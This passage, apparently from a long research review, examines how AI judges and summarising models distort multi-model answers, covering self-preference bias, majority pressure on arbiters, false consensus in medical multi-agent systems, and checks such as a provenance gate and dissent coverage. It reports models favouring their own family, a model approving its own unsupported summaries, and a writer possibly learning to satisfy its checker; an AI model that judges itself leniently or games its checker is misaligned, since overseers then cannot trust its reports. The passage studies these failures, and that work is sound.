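| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Comparing how different judges treat the same answers shows that the Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased towards their own model families. A simpler measure would compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. That would make the Qwen judge look strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest.

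Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Per word, judges assigned about twice as much probability to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

### Whether stronger models are fairer to rivals

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The bias score was how often a judge chose its own answer minus how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

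LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Thirteen models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time, but only three of them had little bias in either direction. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used trusted reference judgements to control for quality, found less self-preference in larger models. Its tests included Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Both results could be right if size helps within a family but differences between families matter more.

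The bias scores also depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would have been right to prefer its rivals' answers. A score for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured itself in the medical study, although that study used different questions and a different measure.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by an average of 31.5% by having the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help. Using a judge from a developer with no model on the panel is simpler and removes the conflict of interest, though not the judge's other biases.

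### Questions without a checkable answer

Questions of judgement may have no answer key, so researchers can only compare the judge with experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

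Models agreed with them between about 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, and every other model's score was consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50% despite strong results on other benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models mean little.

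Part of the problem was that swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The small order effects that Lukassen and colleagues found in judge models from 2026 may therefore not carry over to harder questions.

The models also focused too much on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

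The human choices are an imperfect standard, though. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't share these researchers' preferences, but not necessarily that its judgement is poor. It is still a good reason not to let the model settle a disagreement about which project is worth funding.

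### How to test a judge

Anyone who plans to use a judge repeatedly can test it on their own kind of question. The test below works for questions with known answers, such as whether two drugs interact.

1. Collect labelled answers, including many wrong ones. If the true catch rate is 50%, an estimate from 10 wrong answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 wrong answers. Real mistakes by models are better than planted ones, which may be easier to spot. This step can't detect errors in the labels themselves, such as an interaction that the drug reference omits.

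2. Judge every pair in both orders. This reveals order effects, but a judge that always picks the longer answer will pass.

3. Run each judgement several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published rankings. Five runs of one question can still miss instability, because a judge with a 10% flip rate will give the same verdict all five times in 59% of cases. Flip rates are therefore more reliable when averaged over the whole set. Repetition can't detect a judge that is wrong in the same way every time.

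4. Hide which model wrote each answer. This prevents the judge from reacting to a famous name, as several typed decision models did in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. It does not prevent a judge from favouring its own style.

5. Run judges from other developers on the same answers. If one judge rates its own model's answers higher than the others do, the labels can show whether it is right to do so. Approving its own model's wrong answers more often than the other judges do is evidence of favouritism. This comparison can't detect mistakes that all the judges share.

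6. Calculate separate error rates for right and wrong answers, then apply them to the share of right answers expected in real use. On a test set where half the answers are wrong, only 56% of the typical Singapore judge's approvals would be right, compared with 75% when 70% of answers are right. These averages can still hide a weak area, such as a judge that is strict about doses but lenient about interactions.

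Test results apply only to the version of the judge that was tested, so a new version needs a new test. They also may not hold when the judge evaluates a model trained on its verdicts, because that model may make kinds of mistakes that were not in the test set.

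## How summaries lose or invent agreement

The tests in the previous section check verdicts, not how faithfully a summary reports the models' answers. The most serious reporting error is false consensus, where a summary or final answer reports agreement that the models' outputs don't support. Summaries can also report disputes that don't exist.

### Types of distortion

The table shows how a summary could distort the five answers about the two drugs. Some rows add details to those answers.

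| Distortion | What the models wrote | What the summary reads |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped dissent | Four "safe", one warning | "The models agree that the combination is safe." |
| Weakened dissent | "The first drug slows clearance of the second." | "One model suggests being a little careful." |
| Misattributed dissent | The fifth model gives the warning | "The second model warns of an interaction." |
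| Merged reasons | One model: the liver breaks down neither drug. Another: the liver breaks down both, using different enzymes | "The models agree that the liver poses no problem." |
| Invented compromise | "Safe" and "not safe" | "The combination is safe at half the dose." |
| Headcount or job title as evidence | Four "safe", one warning with a citation | "Four models, including the one acting as a pharmacist, call it safe, so the warning is probably mistaken." |
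| False dispute | "Safe to combine" and "no relevant interaction" | "The models disagree about whether the drugs interact." |

It can be harder to notice that a summary has weakened an objection than that it has left one out, because readers believe they have read the objection. Misattribution does the most harm when a reader tries to check the summary. If a warning is credited to the wrong model, the reader won't find it in that model's answer and may conclude that no model gave it.

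When a summary merges models' different reasons for the same conclusion, it hides any factual disagreement between the models. For example, two models might conclude that a drug combination is safe, one because the liver breaks down both drugs and the other because the liver leaves them unchanged. At least one model is wrong about something important, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

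A summary can invent a compromise that sounds moderate but that none of the models' answers supports. For example, if the models disagree about whether a drug interaction is real, the summary might recommend half the dose. That may still be too much if the interaction is real, and it is too little if it isn't.

### How often medical systems make these errors

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in six published systems. In each system, several copies of one model work on a medical question, often as different specialists, and the system then combines their answers. They ran each system with each of four models on six sets of 100 multiple-choice questions, three using text and three using medical images. This gave 14,400 cases in total.

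The MedAgentAudit method used GPT-5.2 to label the errors in 720 logs, and two clinical experts grouped those labels into a list of ten failure types. Two experts then read more logs and found no failures outside the list. Finally, Gemini-3-Flash audited the cases step by step while the systems ran, without affecting their answers.

To validate this auditor, Zhu and colleagues had clinicians review 400 of the audited steps without seeing the auditor's findings. For each failure type, the sample contained 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not. Three clinicians judged each step, and the majority view counted as correct.

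| Failure type | Share of audited cases | Flags that clinicians confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that the case or image doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 |
| Ignoring the required image or text | 4.59% | 17 |
| Assigning the wrong specialists | 22.71% | 19 |
| Specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 |
| Repeating initial views in discussion | 98.42% | 17 |
| Leaving conflicts unresolved in discussion | 9.33% | 14 |
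| Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% | 14 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 |
| Neglecting contradictions between reasons | 5.48% | 17 |
| Changing the conclusion between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

The clinicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps. The auditor's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.845. But half the steps in this sample were flagged, while in real use most steps are not, so even a low rate of missed failures could add up to a large number.

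Authority bias means the synthesiser accepts an answer because of the speaker's assigned role, or because the answer is long and technical, without checking it against the case. Clinicians confirmed only 13 of the 20 flags for authority bias. If that proportion holds for all the flags, the true rate is closer to 19% than to the flagged rate of 28.76%.

For neglected contradictions, the 5.48% figure may instead be too low. The clinicians confirmed 17 of 20 flags but also found one failure among the 20 unflagged steps. If one in 20 of all unflagged steps contains this failure, the true rate is about 9%. One missed failure is weak evidence for a higher rate, but it shows how uncertain the 5.48% figure is. The clinicians also agreed less about authority bias, neglected contradictions and suppressed minorities than about the other seven types of failure.

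The 5.11% rate for suppressed minority views is a share of all audited cases, including those with no correct minority to suppress because every model agreed or the majority was right. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often a correct minority existed, so the chance of losing a correct dissent could be far higher than 5%. The systems also used copies of a single model, which probably disagree less often than five models from different developers.

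In one of these cases, a minority correctly saw enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) on a brain scan, but the synthesiser sided with the two-vote majority that called them normal. In a case of authority bias, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the synthesiser followed the agent labelled as a radiologist instead. In both cases, the relevant evidence was the scan itself, not the number of votes or an agent's job title.

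In another case, similar to the merged reasons in the table, three specialists chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging a cancer from the lymph nodes. The synthesiser described this as a difference in terminology. This error is the reverse of a false dispute, and probably more dangerous, because it leads readers to believe that someone has already checked the difference and found no conflict.

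Authority bias was more common with images (44% of cases) than with text (14%). It also depended heavily on the model. On text questions, the rate was 3% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for Qwen-3, a small open model. The drug question is a text question, so a strong model's rate of this error may be lower than the headline figure.

Combining answers did not reliably improve accuracy either. On one set of questions about research abstracts, GPT-5.2 alone got 77 out of 100 right, and the six systems built on it got 67 to 72. On a set of very hard exam questions, Gemini-3-Flash alone got 66 right, and the systems built on it got 69 to 73.

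### Why authority bias rises over rounds

Some of the systems write a summary, let the specialists review it, and start another round if the specialists don't accept it. Zhu and colleagues found authority bias in 35.30% of first-round summaries, 63.23% of second-round and 68.75% of third-round ones. They attribute this to the synthesiser treating earlier discussion as if someone had already checked it against the case. A claim that has appeared in two summaries can look established even if it began as one agent's guess.

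However, the later figures come from a small and unusual set of cases. Zhu and colleagues audited 4,802 summaries in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. Most cases stopped after one round because the specialists accepted the summary. The cases that continued were the ones with disputes, so they were also the only ones where a job title could settle a dispute.

Neglected contradictions rose even more steeply, from 3.39% to 53.23% and then 69.79%. Selection could also explain much of this rise, because a synthesiser can only neglect a contradiction where one exists.

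A change in the mix of models explains little of the rise in authority bias. If every model had kept its first-round rates on text and image questions, the second-round mix would have produced a rate of about 37%, well below the actual 63%. The share of image questions also barely changed. The rest of the rise comes from either repeated summarising itself or the greater difficulty of the cases that continued. Comparing the first and second rounds of those 310 cases alone would help to separate the two.

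One of the six systems, ReConcile, has no rates for authority bias, suppressed minorities or neglected contradictions. Its agents discuss the question and then vote, with more confident votes counting for more. The system writes no explanation of the result, so an auditor can't tell whether it ignored a good argument. Voting can still suppress a correct minority, since four wrong votes for "safe" would normally beat one correct warning.

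### How a majority sways the arbiter

The most thoroughly tested cause is the influence of the majority. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model, the representative, reads answers from five other models and gives the user a single final answer. Ko and colleagues instructed between zero and five of those models to argue for a wrong answer, then measured how often the representative was right.

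Most representatives could handle one or two misleading answers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five peers' answers were misleading. When all five were misleading, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Ko and colleagues also tested each representative on the same questions without peers, and found that the peers' answers caused representatives to get questions wrong that they could answer correctly alone.

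Following a majority can be reasonable. If five honest models are each usually right, three matching answers are good evidence, and the representatives had no way of knowing that some of their peers were misleading them. But a majority can also mislead a model without any deception, when several models share an error. In the drug question, a synthesiser that would have spotted the interaction on its own might leave it out after reading four confident answers of "safe".

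With only one misleading peer, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs also lowered accuracy on most tasks. For Qwen2.5 14B, the drop was about 10 percentage points on questions that included the information needed to answer them. More capable peers were more persuasive. Appeals to logic or expertise lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy further on some tasks.

The models in this study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, but a reasoning model that Ko and colleagues tested as the representative was similarly susceptible.

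An implied majority can also have this effect. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 workplace decisions in areas such as hiring and financial compliance. Four copies of a model first decided separately whether to proceed, block or send the case for review. They then read comments that hinted at group support for a wrong decision, without mentioning any votes, and decided again.

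Every model became less accurate. Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 77.6% to 61.2%, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. With neutral comments, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 75.2%, so most of its drop came from the hints rather than the extra text.

The models also had to guess what the other copies had privately decided. Gemini-3.5-Flash guessed wrongly 77% of the time, partly because the researchers wrote the comments to suggest a decision that the group had not made. Showing the models the actual private decisions restored Gemini's accuracy to 78.2%. A synthesiser may therefore do better with each model's recorded answer than with a discussion from which it has to infer those answers.

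Group labels can change how much weight a model gives a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no group label, but 7.6% when the label marked them as outsiders. There was no such drop for human outsiders. An arbiter that knows which answers came from its own model family might therefore discount a correct dissent from another family.

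### Pressure to give one answer

Many arbiters have no way to report a disagreement. The moderator in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, described earlier, must give a single answer and is instructed to choose the shortest if several are equivalent. That makes sense for a quiz question with a one-word answer, but on the drug question, a moderator that treats "safe with monitoring" as equivalent to "safe" would leave out the need for monitoring.

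Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, studied how models handle a conflict when nobody asks about it. The conflict was between instructions in a single prompt, not between other models' answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about summaries. They told five small or mid-sized models to take on two opposing roles at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, without saying which role took priority. The models then did ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

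When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. In the ordinary tasks, the models didn't mention it in half of their responses, and stated that the roles were incompatible in only 7%. The models could evidently recognise the conflict, so something else must explain why they often didn't mention it.

A model can sometimes reasonably omit how it reconciled its instructions, since a person who asks about a bet may not care. But in a summary of conflicting answers, the conflict is part of what the reader needs to know.

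The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and offered a compromise in 30%. But 35% of those compromises leaned towards one role. When the roles were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. A model judge assigned these labels, and judging how far a compromise leans is harder than noticing whether a response mentions a conflict. A summary of the drug answers might lean in a similar way, mentioning both sides but spending most of its words on why the combination is safe.

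Lee and colleagues compared three ways of combining the roles in a prompt. Switching between them changed the mix of outcomes almost nine times as much as rewording one prompt did. Responses more often addressed each role separately when the prompt named two roles, and more often took a side when it blended the roles' traits into one description.

This supports the idea that prompts affect whether a conflict stays visible, but it does not directly test the effect of demanding a single answer. Testing that would require giving the same synthesiser the same conflicting answers, once with instructions to give one conclusion and once without.

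### Compression and fluency

Shortening a text can distort it even when there is only one source and no disagreement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the research papers and abstracts that they summarised. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in any of three ways:

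- A finding about a specific group became a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moved to the present tense.
- A description became a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models were simply asked to summarise them, 65 of the summaries by ChatGPT-4o contained one, as did 89 by LLaMA 3.3 70B and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The count gives a change of tense the same weight as an invented recommendation, which is a more serious fault. Still, the same habit could turn "safe in healthy adults" into "safe". It could also turn "clearance fell in 12 elderly patients" into "the drug slows clearance", which makes a dissent sound stronger than it was.

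Telling models to avoid inaccuracies often made their summaries worse. The number with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the models where Peters and Chin-Yee could control that setting.

Compression alone does not explain these results, since people can evidently shorten the same material without broadening it as much. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 full articles for which a medical journal service had published expert summaries. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing them that the experts' did. The study did not vary summary length, so it can't show how much each additional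 cut broadens the conclusions.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) finds that GPT-5 and some other strong models can produce reasonable summaries of conflicting opinions, though performance varies widely between models. But in the 2026 study by Wu and colleagues described earlier, which used much newer models, merged answers still left out almost half the points that only one model had made.

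Training models to write fluently may also lead them to leave out dissent. A paragraph in which everyone agrees reads more smoothly than one full of exceptions, and developers train models partly on people's preferences for well-written text. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies isolates it. Ko and colleagues' result on long arguments concerns what persuades an arbiter, not whether training for smooth prose makes it omit dissent.

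### Agreement that forms before the summary

An accurate summary can also give a false impression, because the models may have converged before anyone summarised their answers. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with records of 100 real group discussions of the Wason card task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each participant with a copy of a model that started from that person's original answer, then let the copies discuss the puzzle.

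About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, and one silent person with an outdated answer is enough to break a consensus. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on how Shao scored such cases. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. In that comparison, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the model groups in an ordinary chat setting and 95.6% in a reasoning setting. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second one, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

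The agreement was often wrong. The table covers all 100 groups and includes a version of the puzzle with neutral words in place of the letters and numbers, so that the models couldn't rely on having memorised the famous answer. The human figures use the strictest scoring.

| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, original puzzle | 11.0% | 13.0% |
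| Models, chat setting, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Models, reasoning setting, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Models, chat setting, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Models, reasoning setting, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

On the reworded puzzle, the models in the reasoning setting agreed almost every time but were wrong in three-quarters of the groups, so unanimity was a poor sign of accuracy.

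Shao also tested the original puzzle with each model's messages hidden from the others. In the chat setting, full agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32.0% to 4.7%. In the reasoning setting, 91.0% of groups still agreed, all of them on the right answer. Discussion therefore produced most of the agreement in the chat setting, while models in the reasoning setting mostly reached the same answer independently.

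Both settings use the same DeepSeek model. A smaller model from another family, Qwen3-14B, reached full agreement in 65.7% of all groups, again well above the human rate. The pattern may not hold for questions of opinion. In a small test with five groups and 20 people, based on a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, the models shifted less from their starting positions than the people did.

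In the drug example, the fifth model might withdraw its warning after a discussion with the other four. A summary of the final answers could then truthfully report that all five models call the combination safe. The reader could not tell that one model had first objected and cited a source, or whether it changed its answer because of evidence.

### What a summary may leave out

One reply to these complaints is that every summary leaves things out, and a summary that kept every qualification would be useless. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to inspect the votes, dissenting reasons and unresolved contradictions, but many clinicians don't have the time.

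Summaries have to leave out detail, but they can do so without inventing agreement. If four models call a drug combination safe and a fifth warns of an interaction, "The models agree that the combination is safe" is false. "Four models call the combination safe; one warns of an interaction" is accurate and only three words longer, so it would fit in almost any summary.

An omission becomes a distortion when it gives the reader a false belief about what the models concluded, or when it hides something that would change the reader's decision. The summary can leave out the fifth model's description of the enzyme involved and a remark about the price of the second drug. It has to keep the warning and mention that the warning has a citation while the other answers don't, because that affects how seriously the reader should take it.

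Peters and Chin-Yee apply a stricter standard. If someone asks only for a summary, they count any conclusion broader than the original as a fault, even if it is true. They accept that general statements are often useful in science communication when the evidence supports them. In a summary of conflicting answers, the strict standard makes most sense for statements about who agrees with whom, because the reader can't correct those without going back to the originals. A synthesiser has more freedom with background detail.

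Deciding which dissents matter is hard. A model summarising thirty answers with a dozen objections can't report them all, so it has to judge which ones could change a decision. If four models wrongly say that two drugs are safe to take together and a fifth warns against it, a summarising model that shares the majority's mistake may well dismiss the warning as minor.

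## Writing and checking a disagreement report

A synthesiser that turns five answers into a paragraph in one step leaves no record of what it left out. If the work happens in stages, a person can compare each stage's output with the previous one and see where a dissenting view was dropped.

### The procedure

In the drug example, suppose models 1, 2 and 4 answer "safe", model 3 answers "safe with monitoring", and model 5 gives the warning.

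1. Keep the original outputs. Save every answer in full before the models discuss anything, so that a later change of position stays visible.
2. Extract each model's claims and reasons, one answer at a time, so that the majority can't influence how the extractor reads the dissent. Model 5 makes two claims: the combination is unsafe, and the first drug slows clearance of the second. Its reason is a citation.
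3. Align claims that answer the same question. "Safe to combine" and "no relevant interaction" belong together. "Safe with monitoring" answers the same question differently, so it gets its own entry.
4. Record the positions in a table, including where a model is silent.
5. Write the report from the table.
6. Check each sentence of the report against the original answers. Then go through the table and check that every position appears in the report.
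7. Allow "unresolved" as a result, and pass the question to a person if it matters.

For the drug question, step 4 gives this table:

| Question | Models 1, 2 and 4 | Model 3 | Model 5 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the combination safe? | Yes, no source | Yes, with monitoring, no source | No, because of slower clearance | Unresolved |
| Does the first drug slow clearance of the second? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, cites a drug reference | Reference not checked |

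The report could then read:

> Three models answered that the drug combination is safe, and a fourth answered that it is safe with monitoring. A fifth answered that it is unsafe because the first drug slows clearance of the second, and cited a drug reference that no one has checked. None of the other four cited a source or discussed clearance. Whether the combination is safe is unresolved.

The "not addressed" entries show that the other four models' answers didn't cover whether clearance slows. Without those entries, a synthesiser might report a 4–1 vote on a question that only one model answered.

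Extracting claims can introduce errors, such as a dropped qualification. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a method that uses a language model to extract claims and flags passages with several plausible readings. The source text supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted, and Claimify was the least likely of the tested methods to drop context that would change whether a claim is true.

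Attaching a word-for-word quote to each table entry makes step 6 faster, but someone still has to read the quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models on clinical claims and found that the quotes nearly always supported at least part of a claim but often didn't support all of it.

The study by Wu and colleagues is the best test of writing from notes, and its results are mixed. Working from notes, the synthesiser kept 51.1% of the points that only one model had made. When it merged the answers directly, it kept 43.7% and scored 1.87 points lower overall. But the synthesiser's provider returned a different model label for 32 of the 100 direct merges, and on the 68 tasks with matching labels, direct merging scored 1.69 points higher than working from notes. The notes-first method also produced about three times as much text, counting the notes.

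A stronger reason to keep the notes is that people can inspect them. In the structural-steel example, the notes included a warning about incompatible quantities: "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." If an average had still appeared in the answer, a reader could have traced the error to the writing stage. But the writer worked only from the notes and could not recover a point they left out, so step 6 goes back to the original answers.

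### Merging positions by a rule

Once the positions are in a table, a fixed rule can merge them before a model writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* tests this on film reviews. A model first records whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. A rule then merges these records into one overall position, which a model turns into prose.

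The rule comes from belief merging, the study in logic and computer science of how to combine conflicting sets of beliefs. Each possible combination of true and false for the claims is a candidate, and the rule selects the candidate closest to the sources. The Hamming distance between a candidate and a source is the number of claims on which they differ, ignoring claims that the source doesn't address.

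The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes several operators, which combine the distances in different ways:

- Minisum picks the candidate with the smallest total distance from all the sources.
- Minimax picks the candidate whose largest distance from any source is smallest.
- Leximax also starts with the largest distance, but breaks ties by comparing the second largest, then the third, and so on.

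The film study uses minisum and averages any tied candidates. The table applies the distances to the drug question, treating model 3's answer as a plain "safe".

| Candidate | Distance from each of models 1–4 | Distance from model 5 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, clearance not slowed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe, clearance slowed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe, clearance not slowed | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
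| Unsafe, clearance slowed | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Minisum picks "safe, clearance slowed", a combination that no model proposed. Belief merging allows integrity constraints to rule out such unacceptable results. Suppose a pharmacist adds the constraint that slowed clearance is unsafe. Minisum then picks "safe, clearance not slowed", which leaves out model 5's warning entirely.

With the same constraint, minimax leaves a tie between the two "unsafe" candidates, and leximax picks model 5's exact position. Model 5 wins against the other four partly because it made two claims and they made one each. So the answer the patient gets depends on which operator someone chose, even though the five models' answers don't change.

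Without constraints, minisum gives the same result as a separate majority vote on each claim. The film study used no constraints, so minisum would normally drop a view held by one critic in five before the writing model started.

The study covered 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on how clearly they expressed disagreements among critics. The table compares merging first with having the model summarise all the reviews directly.

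| Writing model | Direct summary | Merged positions first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging first helped the two LLaMA models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. Some of the LLaMA gain came from the models producing a summary at all. In the study's example, the film *The Words*, both LLaMA models responded to the direct prompt with code or instructions instead of a summary.

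The scores may also overstate how much disagreement the merged summaries keep. GPT-5's direct summary of *The Words* mentions that the acting got some praise from critics who were mostly negative. The five summaries written from merged positions all contrast good acting with a weak plot, but none mentions a split among the critics. The judge may have counted the contrast between acting and plot as disagreement.

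This method is useful for a disagreement report because it records each source's positions before anyone writes. But merging those positions afterwards removes the information the report is supposed to give.

### The Active Provenance Gate

*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) automates the sentence check in step 6. Its Active Provenance Gate blocks a summary of a discussion among models unless the record supports it. Masłowski and Chudziak tested the gate on 90 runs of a simulated crisis committee with a fixed budget, where conflicting data pushed the models towards deadlock.

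1. The system freezes the transcript and the reference material that the models used.
2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a summary.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether each sentence follows from the record. The support ratio is the number of supported sentences divided by the total number of sentences.
4. If the ratio is at least 0.95, the system publishes the summary. Otherwise, the writer receives the unsupported sentences and tries again, up to three times.
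5. If the summary still falls short, the system publishes a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

A summary of fewer than 20 sentences can't contain any unsupported ones, because 18 out of 19 is only 0.947.

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support ratio, first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average support ratio, after repair | 0.617 | 0.586 |
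| Runs that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

Repair more than doubled the support ratio, but most runs still failed. The first drafts were less well supported when there was less conflict, so pressure to hide conflict can't fully explain the poor support. The checker may also have rejected harmless linking sentences or recommendations that went beyond the record.

The first drafts are a weak baseline because the writer's instructions pushed it towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. Letting the writer answer "unresolved" from the start might have achieved some of the same improvement with less computation, but Masłowski and Chudziak did not test that.

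Using the same model as writer and checker worked badly. In a separate test of 30 runs, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time when it checked its own summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average support ratio of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs that hid irreconcilable positions. The second checker was both a different model and a stronger one, so it is unclear which difference helped. Both models come from Google, so they may also miss the same errors.

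Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people the raw discussion logs alongside an ordinary summary and the gate's output, without revealing which was which. Most participants were students or graduates, mainly in technical subjects. Two-thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. In a scenario that ended in deadlock, 75.8% judged the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence. Average trust in that scenario was 3.27 out of 5 for the report and 2.45 for the ordinary summary. In a scenario with less conflict, about allocating energy, trust was similar for both.

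These participants could see the logs. Someone who sees only a fluent summary has less reason to distrust it, so the study may overstate how readily ordinary readers would prefer the divergence report. The study also included no professional crisis managers working under time pressure.

A more basic problem is that the same kind of model-based checker told the writer what to fix and then measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from the writer learning to satisfy the checker. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and recommend comparing the scores with human labels. The simulated crises, which had conflicts written into them in advance, may also differ from real ones. The gate checks only whether the record supports a sentence, so if all the models repeat the same false claim about a drug, a summary that repeats it will pass.

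### What the support ratio misses

The support ratio counts only sentences that are in the summary. Ten accurate sentences about why four models call the drugs safe would score 1.0, even if the summary left out the only warning.

Dissent coverage is the share of distinct minority positions in the source outputs that the summary reports correctly. A weakened or misattributed position doesn't count as correct. In the drug example, the minority positions are model 3's "safe with monitoring" and model 5's warning. The table compares three possible ten-sentence summaries.

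| Summary | Support ratio | Dissent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A: describes only the three plain "safe" answers | 10/10 = 1.0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| B: reports the monitoring, but reduces the warning to "one model suggests some caution" | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C: reports both positions, but adds an invented half dose | 9/10 = 0.9 | 2/2 = 1.0 |

A gate with a 0.95 threshold would publish A and B but send C back. Deleting one sentence would fix C's serious error, but readers of A would have no sign that anything was missing.

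The minority is right often enough that omitting its answer matters. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), groups of three models split two to one on 39.1% of questions from six benchmarks, and the dissenting model was right in 25.5% of those splits. A summary that reported only the majority answer would therefore have left out the correct answer on about 10% of all questions.

Dissent coverage has weaknesses too. It gives a trivial objection as much weight as a warning about a dangerous interaction, and it is undefined when nobody dissents. It also depends on a complete list of minority positions, so a dissent that the extraction step missed doesn't lower the score.

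Automating the measure is difficult. *ThreadSumm* (2026) does something similar for online discussions by grouping source sentences into five clusters and calculating the share that the summary represents. But it groups sentences by a numerical similarity score, which could put "safe" and "not safe" in the same cluster because their wording is so close.

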